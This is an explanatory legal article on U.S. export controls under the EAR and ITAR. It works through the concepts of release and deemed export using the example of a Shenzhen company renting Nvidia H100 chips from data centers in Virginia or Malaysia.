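# Remote Access to Controlled Technology under U.S. Export Rules: Release, Deemed Exports and Rented Computing Power

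## The two sets of rules and a chip rental to test them on

United States export controls require a person to get a federal licence before sending certain goods, software or technical know-how to other countries or to foreigners. Most of these controls are in two sets of regulations. The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, goods with both civilian and military uses, and some military goods. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover arms. Both developed around things that move or change hands, such as a crate leaving a port or a blueprint passing to a foreign buyer. They are hard to apply to cloud computing, because a customer in one country can use a machine in another without the machine moving. This problem matters most for the chips that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems,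 whose sale to China the United States has restricted since October 2022.

### Who controls what

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the EAR and decides on licence applications. Its authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Act lets the bureau list controlled items, require licences for them, and prohibit unlicensed exports, reexports (movements from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of end user or end use within one foreign country).

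The EAR, which lawyers often call the "dual-use" rules, cover more than goods with both civilian and weapons applications. They extend to any item that warrants control and that no other agency controls exclusively, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 730.3*, a copy of the regulation. BIS's *Part 734*, the part of the EAR on scope, includes nearly everything physically in the United States and nearly everything of U.S. origin wherever it is, so a toaster in an Ohio warehouse is subject to the EAR. So are foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled U.S. content: 25 percent of the value for most destinations, 10 percent for a few under heavy sanctions, and any amount for some sensitive goods. The EAR also cover certain goods that a foreign factory makes directly from U.S. technology or software, and can therefore apply to an Nvidia chip that goes straight from a foundry in Taiwan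 to a buyer elsewhere in Asia. An item that is subject to the EAR doesn't always need an export licence, and the toaster, for example, can go to France without one.

The ITAR apply to the defense articles and defense services on the U.S. Munitions List. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the regulations under section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act. The text that CustomsMobile reproduces defines a defense article as any item or technical data that the list designates, so both a missile part and a drawing of it can be defense articles.

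The EAR do not apply to anything the State Department controls exclusively, so an exporter first determines which department has jurisdiction. Commerce has jurisdiction over a chip for commercial data centers. The ITAR can still apply to a chip rental if a customer loads arms-related files onto the rented machine or the provider ends up helping a foreign customer with a weapon.

The two sets of rules often use different words for similar things, or the same word in different senses. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) attributes this to different agencies drafting them separately for decades, under different statutes and "without much coordination". The 2016 rule aligned only some of the terms.

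### The basic terms

In the EAR, an *item* is a commodity, software or technology, but not a service. BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the regulations, gives the definitions.

A *commodity* is any article, material or supply, such as a chip, that is not software or technology. *Software* is a collection of programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". *Source code* is software in the form a programmer writes and can read. A compiler turns it into *object code*, which a machine can execute but a person can barely read. *Technology* is the information needed to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. It may be recorded in a blueprint, manual or computer-aided design file, or shared in conversation.

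"Use" is also a defined term, meaning operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Technology for use is the information someone needs to do those things. Information that is not technology in this sense is not subject to the EAR at all. A spreadsheet of shoe sales, for example, is neither technology nor software, regardless of who sends it or where it goes.

The ITAR's counterpart is *technical data*. A primer on the legal site JD Supra describes it as the software and other information needed to design, make, operate, repair, test or modify a defense article, including blueprints, photographs, plans and instructions. It excludes anything in the public domain and the general principles that schools and universities teach.

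Under both regimes, a *foreign person* is anyone who is not a U.S. citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as someone with asylum. A Chinese engineer on a work visa is a foreign person but stops being one after getting a green card. The term also covers foreign governments and any company that is neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there. A Shenzhen company can incorporate a Delaware subsidiary that is not a foreign person, so some of the chip rules depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

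The EAR also sort countries into groups. *Country Group D:5* lists the countries under a U.S. arms embargo. BIS draws it from the State Department's list in the ITAR, and the State Department's version prevails if the two differ, according to a note in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. China is in D:5, along with Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau is not, so rules aimed at China tend to read "Country Group D:5 or Macau". Malaysia is in none of the D groups.

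### How to tell whether an export needs a licence

BIS's *Part 732* leads an exporter through the EAR in 29 numbered steps, but four facts do most of the work: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what they will do with it. (There is a fifth, what else the recipient does, which catches dealings such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons-proliferation project.)

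For this purpose, the rules identify an item by its place on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character number. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. BIS calls the chips and the products containing them *advanced computing items*. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list, such as a toaster, is labeled EAR99.

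The exporter next checks the destination. Most entries list one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and the exporter looks up the reason and the country in a chart. An X in the cell means the export needs a licence. The chart is not enough for the AI chips, because a separate provision, eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, sets out their country rules entry by entry.

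The questions about the recipient and the purpose apply to every item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the list. The regulations center on ten "general prohibitions". Three depend on the list and the countries involved, and the other seven restrict conduct, such as dealing with a person under a denial order or supplying a forbidden end use. An exporter may not ship even a toaster to someone whom BIS has barred from receiving U.S. exports.

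A transaction that requires a licence may still be allowed. A licence exception may lift the requirement. If no exception applies, BIS reviews the application under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial.

Take a sale of 1,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI training chip, to a company with its headquarters in Shenzhen. The H100 falls under 3A090.a, the upper tier of that entry. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that chips in this tier need a licence for every destination outside the United States when the buyer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS first imposed this requirement in November 2023. The company therefore cannot avoid it by taking delivery in Malaysia. (Malaysia has needed no such link to China since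 November 19, 2026, when, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports, BIS extended the licence requirement to advanced chips bound for that country generally, with an exclusion for qualifying U.S.-headquartered recipients.)

In January 2026 BIS moved some exports from the United States to users in China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to a list of conditions. The change covers chips up to roughly the class of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100 with faster memory. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies located elsewhere. Under that policy, the Shenzhen company had a better chance of a licence for chips delivered to Shenzhen than for the same chips delivered to its own server hall in Malaysia.

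The headquarters requirement does not apply to chips that the company buys and leaves in a rack in Virginia, because they have not gone to a destination outside the United States.

### The rental

Now suppose that the company rents chips instead of buying them. It uses 1,000 H100s from a cloud provider for 90 days to train a language model. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider owns, houses, powers and repairs the hardware, and the customer pays for time on it. At eight chips to a server, the rental takes up 125 servers and totals 2.16 million chip-hours. The provider acquired the chips lawfully and keeps possession of them throughout the rental.

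The provider opens an account and issues login credentials, typically a password or a cryptographic key. An engineer logs in from an ordinary laptop and uploads the company's training program and its data, which for a language model is mostly text. The servers load the program, split the work among the chips and run it. The chips exchange intermediate results many times a minute, but this heavy traffic stays on cables inside the building. The engineer receives progress logs, error messages and periodic saved copies of the model. At the end the company downloads the finished model, a file of numbers called weights. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's drive.

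The chip does not move, and neither do its circuit design files or manufacturing instructions. The provider could not share those files or instructions, because Nvidia and its foundry do not give them to chip buyers. The servers do hold some Nvidia software, largely as object code, such as the driver that lets programs use the chip. The engineer's program calls this software, but the engineer does not need to see how it works internally.

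The legal answer may depend on where the chips and the people are, so the example varies both locations. The data center is in either Virginia or Johor, Malaysia. The engineer is in either Shenzhen or San Jose, California. In the San Jose variant, the engineer is a Chinese citizen on a work visa and therefore a foreign person. In the table, the engineer already has the code and the data.

| Data center | Engineer | What crosses a border |
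|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Shenzhen | Code and data enter the United States from China; logs and the model go back |
| Virginia | San Jose | Nothing, until someone sends the model to Shenzhen |
| Johor | Shenzhen | Traffic between China and Malaysia, none of which need touch the United States |
| Johor | San Jose | Code and data leave the United States for Malaysia; logs and the model come back |

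The finished model is the one valuable thing that the company carries away. The EAR cover some model weights under entry 4E091, and the text in force in June 2026 required a licence to send those weights to any country. But the entry applies only to models whose training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and it excludes models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published one. A thousand H100s running at full capacity for 90 days at 16-bit precision, a common setting for training, perform about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The entry also dates from a January 2025 rule, and BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. The company's model is therefore not the concern of these controls, and if the rental needs a licence, the reason has to be the chips.

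BIS (2023) justified the chip restrictions by pointing to AI models trained on advanced chips, which can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. A model trained on a rented chip is no different from one trained on a chip the company owns. An owner does keep the hardware for years and can resell it or take it apart, whereas a renter loses access after 90 days, or sooner if the provider closes the account. For a company that wants to train one model, these differences may not matter much.

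A seller needs a licence to sell the Shenzhen company 1,000 H100s for delivery in Johor, and under the January 2026 policy BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. Does a provider in Johor also need a licence to rent the company the same chips, in the same building, for as long as the training takes? Would a provider in Virginia need one? The export, if there is one, could be giving the company credentials, running its program on the chips, or sending the trained model to Shenzhen at the end. None of these is a shipment of the chips, and whether any of them counts depends on how the regulations define "export".

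## Export and release: why disclosure counts and use does not

Section 734.13 of the EAR defines three kinds of export: sending an item out of the United States, disclosing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, and transferring a spacecraft to a foreign person. Using an item remotely from another country is not one of them. BIS wrote this definition in its 2016 definitions rule, which took effect that September, and BIS's August 2026 edition of Part 734 shows no amendment to it since.

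### Exports, reexports and in-country transfers

The ordinary kind of export is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. An item has to leave the country, whether it is a crate of chips on a freighter, a chip in hand luggage or a circuit diagram attached to an email. A stopover doesn't change the destination, so chips that fly to Shenzhen by way of Singapore are an export to China. A commenter on the draft rule asked BIS to add "release" after "actual shipment", but the bureau declined because it regards release as a separate concept with its own definition.

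The second kind of export is "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The EAR calls this a deemed export because nothing crosses a border. This part of the definition does not cover object code, so a foreign employee in Ohio can run a controlled program in its compiled form without anyone making a deemed export. Showing that employee the program's source code may be a deemed export.

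The definition of export includes transferring the registration, control or ownership of a spacecraft, because a satellite can be sold without leaving its orbit. For most spacecraft, this applies only if the recipient is in, or a national of, a D:5 country. There is no similar provision for computers, although a renter also gains some control over a machine without taking delivery.

*Reexport* has the same structure for events abroad. It covers movement between foreign countries, disclosure in one foreign country to a national of another, and the handover of a spacecraft. BIS confirmed to a commenter that sending something to the United States is not a reexport, and the EAR do not regulate imports. The Shenzhen engineer's upload of code to Virginia is therefore not a controlled event.

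An *in-country transfer* is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country, and nothing has to move. Before 2016 the definition required a shipment, transmission or release from one person to another within that country. Four commenters complained that the new wording expanded the controls and made exporters responsible for changes they could neither know about nor prevent. BIS replied that a change of end use matters because agencies approve a licence for the use stated in the application and might have refused it for a different one.

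The definition of an in-country transfer comes closer to covering the Johor rental than anything in the definition of export. The chips stay in their rack, but a new customer begins to use them. The wording alone does not make clear whether that customer becomes the chips' end user or the provider remains the end user because it keeps and runs the machines. A provider that bought its chips under a BIS licence faces a clearer limit. The licence covers only the end uses and parties in the application, and a standard condition forbids any other in-country transfer made without a required licence. If the provider told BIS that it would serve Malaysian banks, it would have good reason to check before taking on the Shenzhen company. The issue cannot arise in Virginia, because an in-country transfer happens only within a foreign country.

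Two commenters asked how the rules treat services. BIS answered that, unlike the ITAR, the EAR "do not control services as such", with two exceptions at the time: work by U.S. persons on missiles and on chemical or biological weapons, and servicing an item involved in a violation. Outside those exceptions, an exporter checks whether any commodity, software or technology is sent somewhere in the course of the service. Renting out computing time is a service, so on this approach the provider has to check whether the customer receives an item.

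### When an inspection becomes a release

Remote access doesn't move the chips, so any export would have to occur through disclosure. Under § 734.15, technology or software is released when a foreign person's "visual or other inspection" of an item reveals technology or source code subject to the EAR, or when technology or source code is exchanged with a foreign person orally or in writing, in the United States or abroad. Such an exchange could be a phone call, an email or a training session. The section also requires anyone who causes a release, for example by using a password to open a database, to have the same authorization an exporter would need.

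Inspecting equipment releases technology only if the inspection "reveals" it, a word the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added in 2016. The bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) contains the older text, under which technology was released through "visual inspection by foreign nationals of U.S.-origin equipment and facilities". Read literally, this meant any factory tour with a foreign visitor was a release, even if the visitor learned nothing. BIS dropped the phrase and explained that a person who sees equipment can't necessarily learn any technology from it. Much of what is visible about a machine also isn't technology subject to the EAR.

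BIS gave the example that seeing an item "briefly" is "not necessarily sufficient" to release the technology for developing or producing it, so a long look by an expert at exposed parts could still be a release. "Other" inspection can also include listening and touching. BIS also said that a foreign person's "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access by definition reveals nothing. The release occurs when the person actually learns the content.

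BIS declined requests in three comments to add "actually" or "substantively" to the regulation because it considered the intent clear enough. The stricter wording therefore appears only in the bureau's explanation of the rule. BIS did agree to change the draft definition of technology, which referred to information "gleaned" through visual inspection, to say "revealed" instead. A commenter had argued that "revealed" was more objective, since what someone gleans depends on that person's ability, which nobody else can know or measure. The change suggests that the test is mainly about what an item shows, and less about what an exceptionally clever observer could work out from it.

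### How the ITAR differ

The State Department revised its own terms on the same day in June 2016. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2016) created a definition of release for the ITAR, partly to bring them closer to the EAR. The current wording is in the Department of State's *Part 120—Purpose and Definitions*, at § 120.50 for export and § 120.56 for release. The language on inspection and exchange is almost the same as the EAR's, with "defense article" in place of "item" and "technical data" in place of "technology or source code". The differences are elsewhere:

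| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| What a person can release | Technology and source code | Technical data, including software directly related to a defense article |
| Handover without movement | Spacecraft | Aircraft, vessels and satellites |
| Changes within one foreign country | A new end use or end user | A new end use or end user, or a temporary transfer to a third party |
| Services | Not an export in themselves | A defense service for a foreign person is an export, in the United States or abroad |
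| Passwords and decryption keys | Using one to cause a release needs the same authorization as an export | Using one to let a foreign person view or possess unencrypted data is itself a release |

The ITAR's definition of software includes application programs and operating systems and does not distinguish between source code and object code. A foreign person who receives a compiled program for aiming a missile can therefore receive technical data without seeing any source code. The ITAR also have a provision on temporary transfers, which would cover an army unit lending a controlled night-vision scope to another organisation in the same country for a week. The EAR have no equivalent. Such a transfer resembles a rental, but the provision applies only to defense articles, which do not include a commercial H100.

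The largest difference is that defense services count as exports. A U.S. company that performs such a service for a foreign customer is exporting, even if no hardware or documents change hands. This affects a chip rental only if the provider's help relates to a weapon or another defense article.

Some institutions describe the ITAR's inspection rule as stricter than its text. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory in California, lists laboratories that expose controlled technology as an example of a deemed export, and adds that under the ITAR visual access equals export. The ITAR's text uses the same verb as the EAR's, so an inspection counts only if it reveals technical data. The stricter reading is safer to teach at a laboratory that can't check what each visitor has understood.

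### Technology for "use" and the act of using

Many entries on the EAR's Commerce Control List cover technology for the "development", "production" or "use" of an item. For "use", these entries control information for six activities, from operation to refurbishing. They don't make switching the item on and working with it a controlled event.

The six activities are joined by "and", so information falls under an entry for "use" technology only if it covers all six. BIS published this policy in 2006 and kept it in 2016. A booklet that explains only how to operate a controlled machine tool doesn't meet the test, though a full set of service manuals, from installation to refurbishing, could. A commenter asked for a note in the regulation to make this explicit, and BIS replied that the word "and" already did so.

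Some entries, however, name one or two of the activities separately, often with "or" between them. If an entry controls technology for installation, an installation guide alone can fall under it. Three commenters asked BIS to remove the separate list of activities from the general definition of technology, or to limit it to military items. BIS kept it because many entries depend on it. An exporter with an operating manual therefore has to check whether the particular entry covers "use", in quotation marks, or operation on its own.

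Entries may also be limited to "required" technology, meaning the portion that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. BIS gives the example of a product that needs a licence only if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Three production techniques together get it to 399 megahertz, and two more get it to 400 or above, so only those two are "required". By the same reasoning, instructions for sending a job to an H100 would not be "required", because they do not give the chip its speed.

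Information that no entry on the control list covers can still be technology subject to the EAR. BIS classifies it as EAR99. A provider's private guide to operating its cluster is probably in this category. Emailing the guide from Virginia to Shenzhen is an export, but the control list does not require a licence for it.

Under Berkeley Lab's guidance, letting a foreign national use controlled equipment can be a deemed export if the use meets the "use technology" threshold. A visiting scientist who runs samples through an instrument for an afternoon is unlikely to meet that threshold, but it might be met by one who trains for months as the instrument's sole technician and learns to install, service and rebuild it.

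### Four hard cases

Suppose a Chinese executive tours the data center in Virginia and sees the servers with their covers on. The metal cases, lights and cabling reveal no information necessary to develop or produce the chip, so there is no release. If a technician removes a cover and the executive spends an hour photographing the circuit board, the answer is less certain. It depends on whether the photographs contain technology, not on how long the visit lasted. Seeing a design drawing on the wall would be more clearly a problem than seeing the server.

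A customer might also learn to program the chips from a manual on the manufacturer's public website. The manual may well contain operating information, but unclassified technology is "published", and so not subject to the EAR, once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on a public website is enough, and copyright does not count as a restriction. One commenter called this a loophole because the site could be obscure and the posting brief, but BIS kept the rule. However, sending the customer a manual that the manufacturer supplies only under a confidentiality agreement can be a release.

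The ITAR are stricter here. The Department of State's definition of the public domain lists specific channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and open conferences in the United States. Any other form of public release counts only if the responsible government department has approved it first. If a company puts a missile manual on a website without that approval, the manual is still subject to the ITAR.

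The hardest case is a customer who never sees a document but runs thousands of small test programs and times them. Data can be read faster from nearby memory than from distant memory, so the timings can indicate how large each level of memory is and how the chip arranges it. This might be "other inspection", since that phrase does not require the inspector to be near the item. There are two reasons to doubt that it is usually a release. Memory sizes and delays describe how a finished chip behaves, and a rival would need much more to design or manufacture one. BIS's preference for "revealed" over "gleaned" also counts against treating a customer's own deductions as disclosure. But BIS did not discuss measurement in the 2016 rule, and if a customer reconstructed a controlled design feature in enough detail to copy it, a literal reading of § 734.15 could cover that.

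Finally, consider a chip designer that keeps its design files on a cloud provider's servers, where a foreign administrator has permission to open them. While the administrator leaves them closed, there is only potential access, and under the EAR no release has occurred. Once the administrator opens a file and sees the design, there has been one. Copying an unencrypted file to a laptop in another country is a transmission whether or not anyone reads it, so it can be an export or reexport without a release. Under the ITAR, using a password to possess unencrypted technical data is enough for a release, and the administrator need not look at it. (Encryption changes the result under both sets of rules.)

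### What the renter receives

The Shenzhen company gets login credentials, computing time, logs and a trained model. The credentials are neither a chip nor information about how to design or make one. They raise a separate issue because BIS added a provision in December 2024 that controls software licence keys at the same level as the hardware they allow someone to use. Whether a cloud password counts as such a key depends on the rules for keys, not on whether the password reveals technology.

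Running the training program reveals nothing controlled either. The engineer can see how quickly the job progresses and how much memory it uses, but uses the Nvidia driver without reading its source code. If the company downloaded a copy of the driver from Virginia, the transmission would be an export of the driver, which has its own classification, but not of the chip.

Sending the model from a server in Virginia to Shenzhen is probably an export. All items in the United States are subject to the EAR, apart from exclusions such as published software, and this includes files that a foreign customer put there. But a model of this size needs no licence under the entry for model weights, and the controls on the H100 don't apply to a file just because an H100 produced it.

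A release is most likely to happen during customer support. If the training run keeps crashing, a technician might send the engineer a confidential hardware document from Nvidia or the source code of a controlled diagnostic program. Sending either is a written exchange that may need a licence, even though the rental doesn't. A provider can avoid the problem by fixing the fault and telling the engineer only that the machine works again.

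An ordinary renter receives no released technology about the chips, wherever the data center is. Neither does the engineer in San Jose, who gets the same logs and model. But if a technician in the United States handed that engineer the confidential document, the handover would be a deemed export to China, even though the document never left California.

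## Deemed exports: releases to foreign persons in the United States

Under the deemed-export rule, a technician in California who hands a Chinese engineer a controlled chip document is treated as exporting it to China. The rationale, according to the Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), is that a person who learns something in the United States can easily carry the knowledge abroad. In 2005 the Commerce Department considered using the rule to control foreigners' use of American laboratory equipment, but decided against it.

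### What counts as a deemed export

The deemed export rule covers only technology and source code, so a university can let a Chinese visitor use a controlled laser without making a deemed export. Showing the visitor controlled design drawings for the laser is a deemed export.

The recipient has to be a foreign person in the United States. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* mention tourists, students, sailors, airline staff and diplomats, so neither a job nor a long stay is necessary.

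To determine whether a deemed export needs a licence, a company looks up the technology on the control list and checks the recipient's country, much as it would for a shipment there. It can skip this check if the information is not subject to the EAR, as with published material, the results of research meant for publication, and teaching from a university's course catalog. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004) gives the example of a course on designing and making high-performance machine tools. A university could teach it to foreign graduate students without a licence, but a company that taught them the same material as a proprietary course would need one.

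Whether a release is a deemed export does not depend on what the recipient plans to do with the knowledge. The regulations once counted a release inside the United States as an export if the exporter knew or intended that the data would leave the country, but BIS dropped that condition in 1994. BIS still distinguished between a country and its nationals when deciding on licences. A BIS lawyer concluded in 1997 that the laws against exports to Iran and Iraq did not prevent the bureau from licensing releases to Iranians and Iraqis in the United States. Between fiscal year 2000 and June 2003, BIS approved 78 of 107 applications for such releases. The Inspector General, the department's internal auditor, objected that if a release to an Iranian is an export to Iran, the general policy of denying exports to Iran ought to apply.

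### Which country the export reaches

Under the EAR, a deemed export is treated as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If someone is a citizen of one country and a permanent resident of another, the more recent status generally governs, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*.

The ITAR's test is broader. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Export* section, a release of technical data to a foreign person is an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency.

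| Engineer in the United States | Country under the EAR | Countries under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | China | China |
| Former Iranian citizen, now a Canadian citizen | Canada | Iran and Canada |
| Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada | Canada | China and Canada |
| Chinese citizen with a U.S. green card | None | None |

The EAR's test is easier for an employer to apply because it usually depends on one document. It also allows someone with long-standing ties to an embargoed country to be treated as a national of another. The ITAR avoid that result, but they treat a person who left Iran as a baby the same as one who left last year. The Advisory Committee thought the Commerce test was also too crude, because it did not adequately distinguish between someone raised in Iran who had only recently become British and someone who had moved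 to Britain shortly after birth.

### Releases outside the United States

A *deemed reexport* is a release of controlled technology in one foreign country to a person from another. If a company in Johor shows controlled technology to a Chinese technician there, it makes a deemed reexport to China, but showing it to a Malaysian technician isn't a deemed reexport. The EAR again determine the person's country by most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR's rule on reexports, 22 C.F.R. § 120.51, uses the same longer list of countries as its rule on exports.

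Under section 734.20 of the EAR, foreign employers do not need many of these licences. There is no deemed reexport if the company may lawfully hold the technology and knows that the employee's country could receive it from the United States without a licence or under a licence exception. The section also has provisions for permanent and regular employees, with the simplest rules for those who are nationals only of countries in Group A:5, a list of close U.S. partners.

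For other employees, the company needs effective procedures against diversion and a further safeguard, such as a security clearance from the host government, or screening for "substantive contacts" with D:5 countries combined with a non-disclosure agreement. These contacts include regular travel to those countries, a home there, or a salary from there. Under the section as published by BIS, nationality alone does not bar an employee from access, but substantive contacts create a presumed risk of diversion. This comes closer to judging a person's actual ties than anything in the basic rule. However, the section doesn't help a provider in Johor that releases technology to a customer, because the customer isn't its employee.

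### The dispute over operating equipment

Congress had ordered yearly reviews of whether export controls were keeping sensitive technology from countries of concern. For the 2004 review, the Inspector General's staff visited nine universities and surveyed two of the Commerce Department's scientific agencies. They found that many officials had never considered whether letting foreigners work with controlled equipment might involve a deemed export.

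One of the inspectors' examples was fermenters, which are tanks for growing microbes. The EAR control technology for fermenters of 20 litres or more because the tanks could help to produce biological weapons. Two of the nine universities had fermenters of 250 and 300 litres, in facilities that were usually open to any student, researcher or employee. The inspectors also found a controlled five-axis machine tool at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce laboratory in Maryland. About 45 foreign guest researchers worked in that part of the institute at a time, and it was unclear which of them had access to the machine or its manual.

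Because the definition of "use" joined six activities, from operation to refurbishing, with the word "and", some senior BIS officials held that technology counted as "use" technology only if it covered all six. The Inspector General replied that hardly anyone in a laboratory does all six. On BIS's reading, the goal of controlling the technology for a fermenter became "almost unobtainable". Two of the four international agreements on sensitive exports defined "use" either with "or" or as a plain list, and a Defense Department agency read it as "and/or". The Inspector General recommended that BIS modify the definition, and reported that senior BIS officials had agreed to the "and/or" reading at the final meeting.

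On March 28, 2005, BIS asked for public comment on the idea in *Revision and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements*, which set out a definition with a plain "or" and attributed it to the Inspector General. BIS also asked for comments on a second recommendation, to base the licence requirement on a person's country of birth. Under that rule, someone born in Iran who had become a Canadian citizen would count as Iranian.

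After the change to "or", the EAR would still have controlled information, so operating a machine would not in itself have been an export. But the Inspector General argued that a foreigner who uses controlled equipment has most likely received some instruction in how to use it, and that this instruction is technology. With "or" in the definition, instruction in operating the machine could be enough to require a licence. In practice, a laboratory could hardly let a newcomer use the equipment without some instruction.

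Universities objected at once. The Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research universities, expressed "grave concern" in its *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004). According to Physics Today's *Proposed export restrictions alarm US researchers*, Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities said that the new definition would extend deemed-export licensing even to basic operation of controlled laboratory equipment. Smith and others expected compliance to take hundreds of hours of staff time and cost millions of dollars.

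BIS received 311 comments, including submissions from 88 academic institutions, 25 trade associations and 22 companies. The comments filled 1,176 pages, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Some companies expected little to change, writing that they already read the definition as if it contained "or". There were no reliable figures for either the risk or the burden. Other commenters pointed out that the Inspector General had not found any illegal transfers of "use" technology, and BIS observed that commenters often gave the number of foreigners they employed but generally not the number of controlled machines they owned.

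BIS withdrew the proposal on May 31, 2006. In its Federal Register (2006) notice, BIS said it kept citizenship and permanent residency as the test because they reflect a person's choice of country, while birthplace does not. Commenters had also warned that employers who sorted staff by birthplace might break discrimination and privacy laws.

BIS kept "and" in the definition for a reason that bears directly on rented chips. It explained that someone who learned all six activities would know enough to copy the equipment or improve its performance. The controls on "use" technology date from the Cold War, when the United States and its allies worried that the Eastern Bloc would reverse-engineer Western machines. If the definition used "or", BIS wrote, "mere operation of a controlled item" could trigger a licence requirement, which would add many applications "without a corresponding benefit to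 national security".

That answer makes sense if the danger is that someone will copy the equipment, but less sense if the danger is what they can do with it. Someone can grow a pathogen in a fermenter without knowing how to build one, and the Advisory Committee itself warned in 2007 that terrorists might use biology equipment to make toxins. The same is true of AI chips, since the Shenzhen company can get the trained model it wants without learning how to copy an H100.

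Even so, the plain "or" would probably not have covered the rental. A company that already knows how to run its training program, or learns from a public manual, doesn't need controlled instructions from the provider. To control the rental, BIS would have had to control operation itself, which neither the Inspector General nor BIS proposed.

### The advisory committee's report

BIS responded to the volume of comments by setting up the Advisory Committee, a panel from industry, universities and government led by Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms maker Lockheed Martin. The committee's main conclusion, reported on December 20, 2007, was that the deemed-export rules no longer served their purpose and needed replacing.

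The committee saw that the word "and" created a weakness, because two people could each learn a different three of the six activities and together gain full knowledge of the equipment without needing a licence. But it advised BIS to keep the word if the rest of the system stayed as it was, because people understood it reasonably well and university research depended on it.

The committee proposed a seven-step test for the whole system. An official would consider the person's likely loyalties, whether the military application was truly significant, and whether the knowledge was available elsewhere. Organisations that qualified as "trusted entities" could share much of their technology internally without separate licences. The National Foreign Trade Council described a letter in which twelve business groups questioned whether the recommendations were practical (NFTC 2008). The regulations still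 follow the older design.

### The exclusion for AI chips

BIS exempted deemed exports from the main licence requirements for advanced computing when it first imposed the chip controls in October 2022. It kept the exemption a year later in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and asked for comments on it. Under the text in force on June 8, 2026, as reproduced in the eCFR, the requirements "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports".

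The chip controls cover technology as well as chips, so without the exemption they would require Nvidia to get a licence before showing the H100's controlled design to a Chinese engineer in its California offices. The exemption removes that requirement, although the disclosure is still a deemed export. If Nvidia emails the same design to Shenzhen, or the engineer takes a copy home to China, that is an ordinary export and the licence requirement applies.

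The exemption removes only these requirements. A chip designer still has to check whether the design file also falls under another control list entry that has no such exemption, and whether the engineer is on a list of restricted parties.

BIS has not extended the chip exemption to all advanced technology, which shows that the exemption is a policy choice and does not follow from the nature of deemed exports. For certain quantum items, a company needs a licence to release controlled technology to a new employee whose most recent citizenship is Chinese, though not to one whose most recent citizenship is French. BIS exempted people who already had their jobs on September 6, 2024, provided they were not on a restricted list.

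Companies' reliance on foreign engineers may explain much of that choice. Semiconductor companies accounted for about 78 percent of deemed-export applications in fiscal year 2003, and the Advisory Committee noted in 2007 that non-citizens were earning two-thirds of the engineering doctorates at U.S. universities. A licence requirement for chip designs would heavily burden the American companies whose lead the controls are meant to protect.

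### The four versions of the rental

No version of the Shenzhen company's 90-day rental produces a deemed export or deemed reexport. To show where the rules would begin to apply, the last column of the table adds a transfer of technology in which a data center staff member gives the engineer a controlled H100 design file that is subject to the EAR. An ordinary rental does not include such a transfer.

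| Data center | Engineer | Rental alone | Rental plus a design file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Shenzhen | No deemed export | Ordinary export to China; needs a licence |
| Virginia | San Jose | No deemed export | Deemed export to China; exempt from the chip licence requirements |
| Johor | Shenzhen | No deemed reexport | Ordinary reexport to China; needs a licence |
| Johor | San Jose | No deemed export or reexport | Deemed export to China, because the engineer is in the United States; exempt from the chip licence requirements |

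The engineer's location determines whether the disclosure is an ordinary export or a deemed one, and so whether the exemption is available; the data center's location makes little difference. A provider contesting a doubtful release, such as a customer's measurements of the chip, would be in a stronger position if the customer were in San Jose.

### Why the rule fits a rental badly

A company that rents chips because it cannot import them will often have its engineers in its home country. The deemed-export rule covers only releases inside the United States, and the deemed-reexport rule covers only people who receive technology in a country other than their own, so neither applies to a Chinese engineer working in Shenzhen.

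If the engineer, a Chinese citizen, comes to San Jose and uses the controlled hardware from there, the deemed export rule's geographical requirement is met. The rule still does not apply, because there has been no release.

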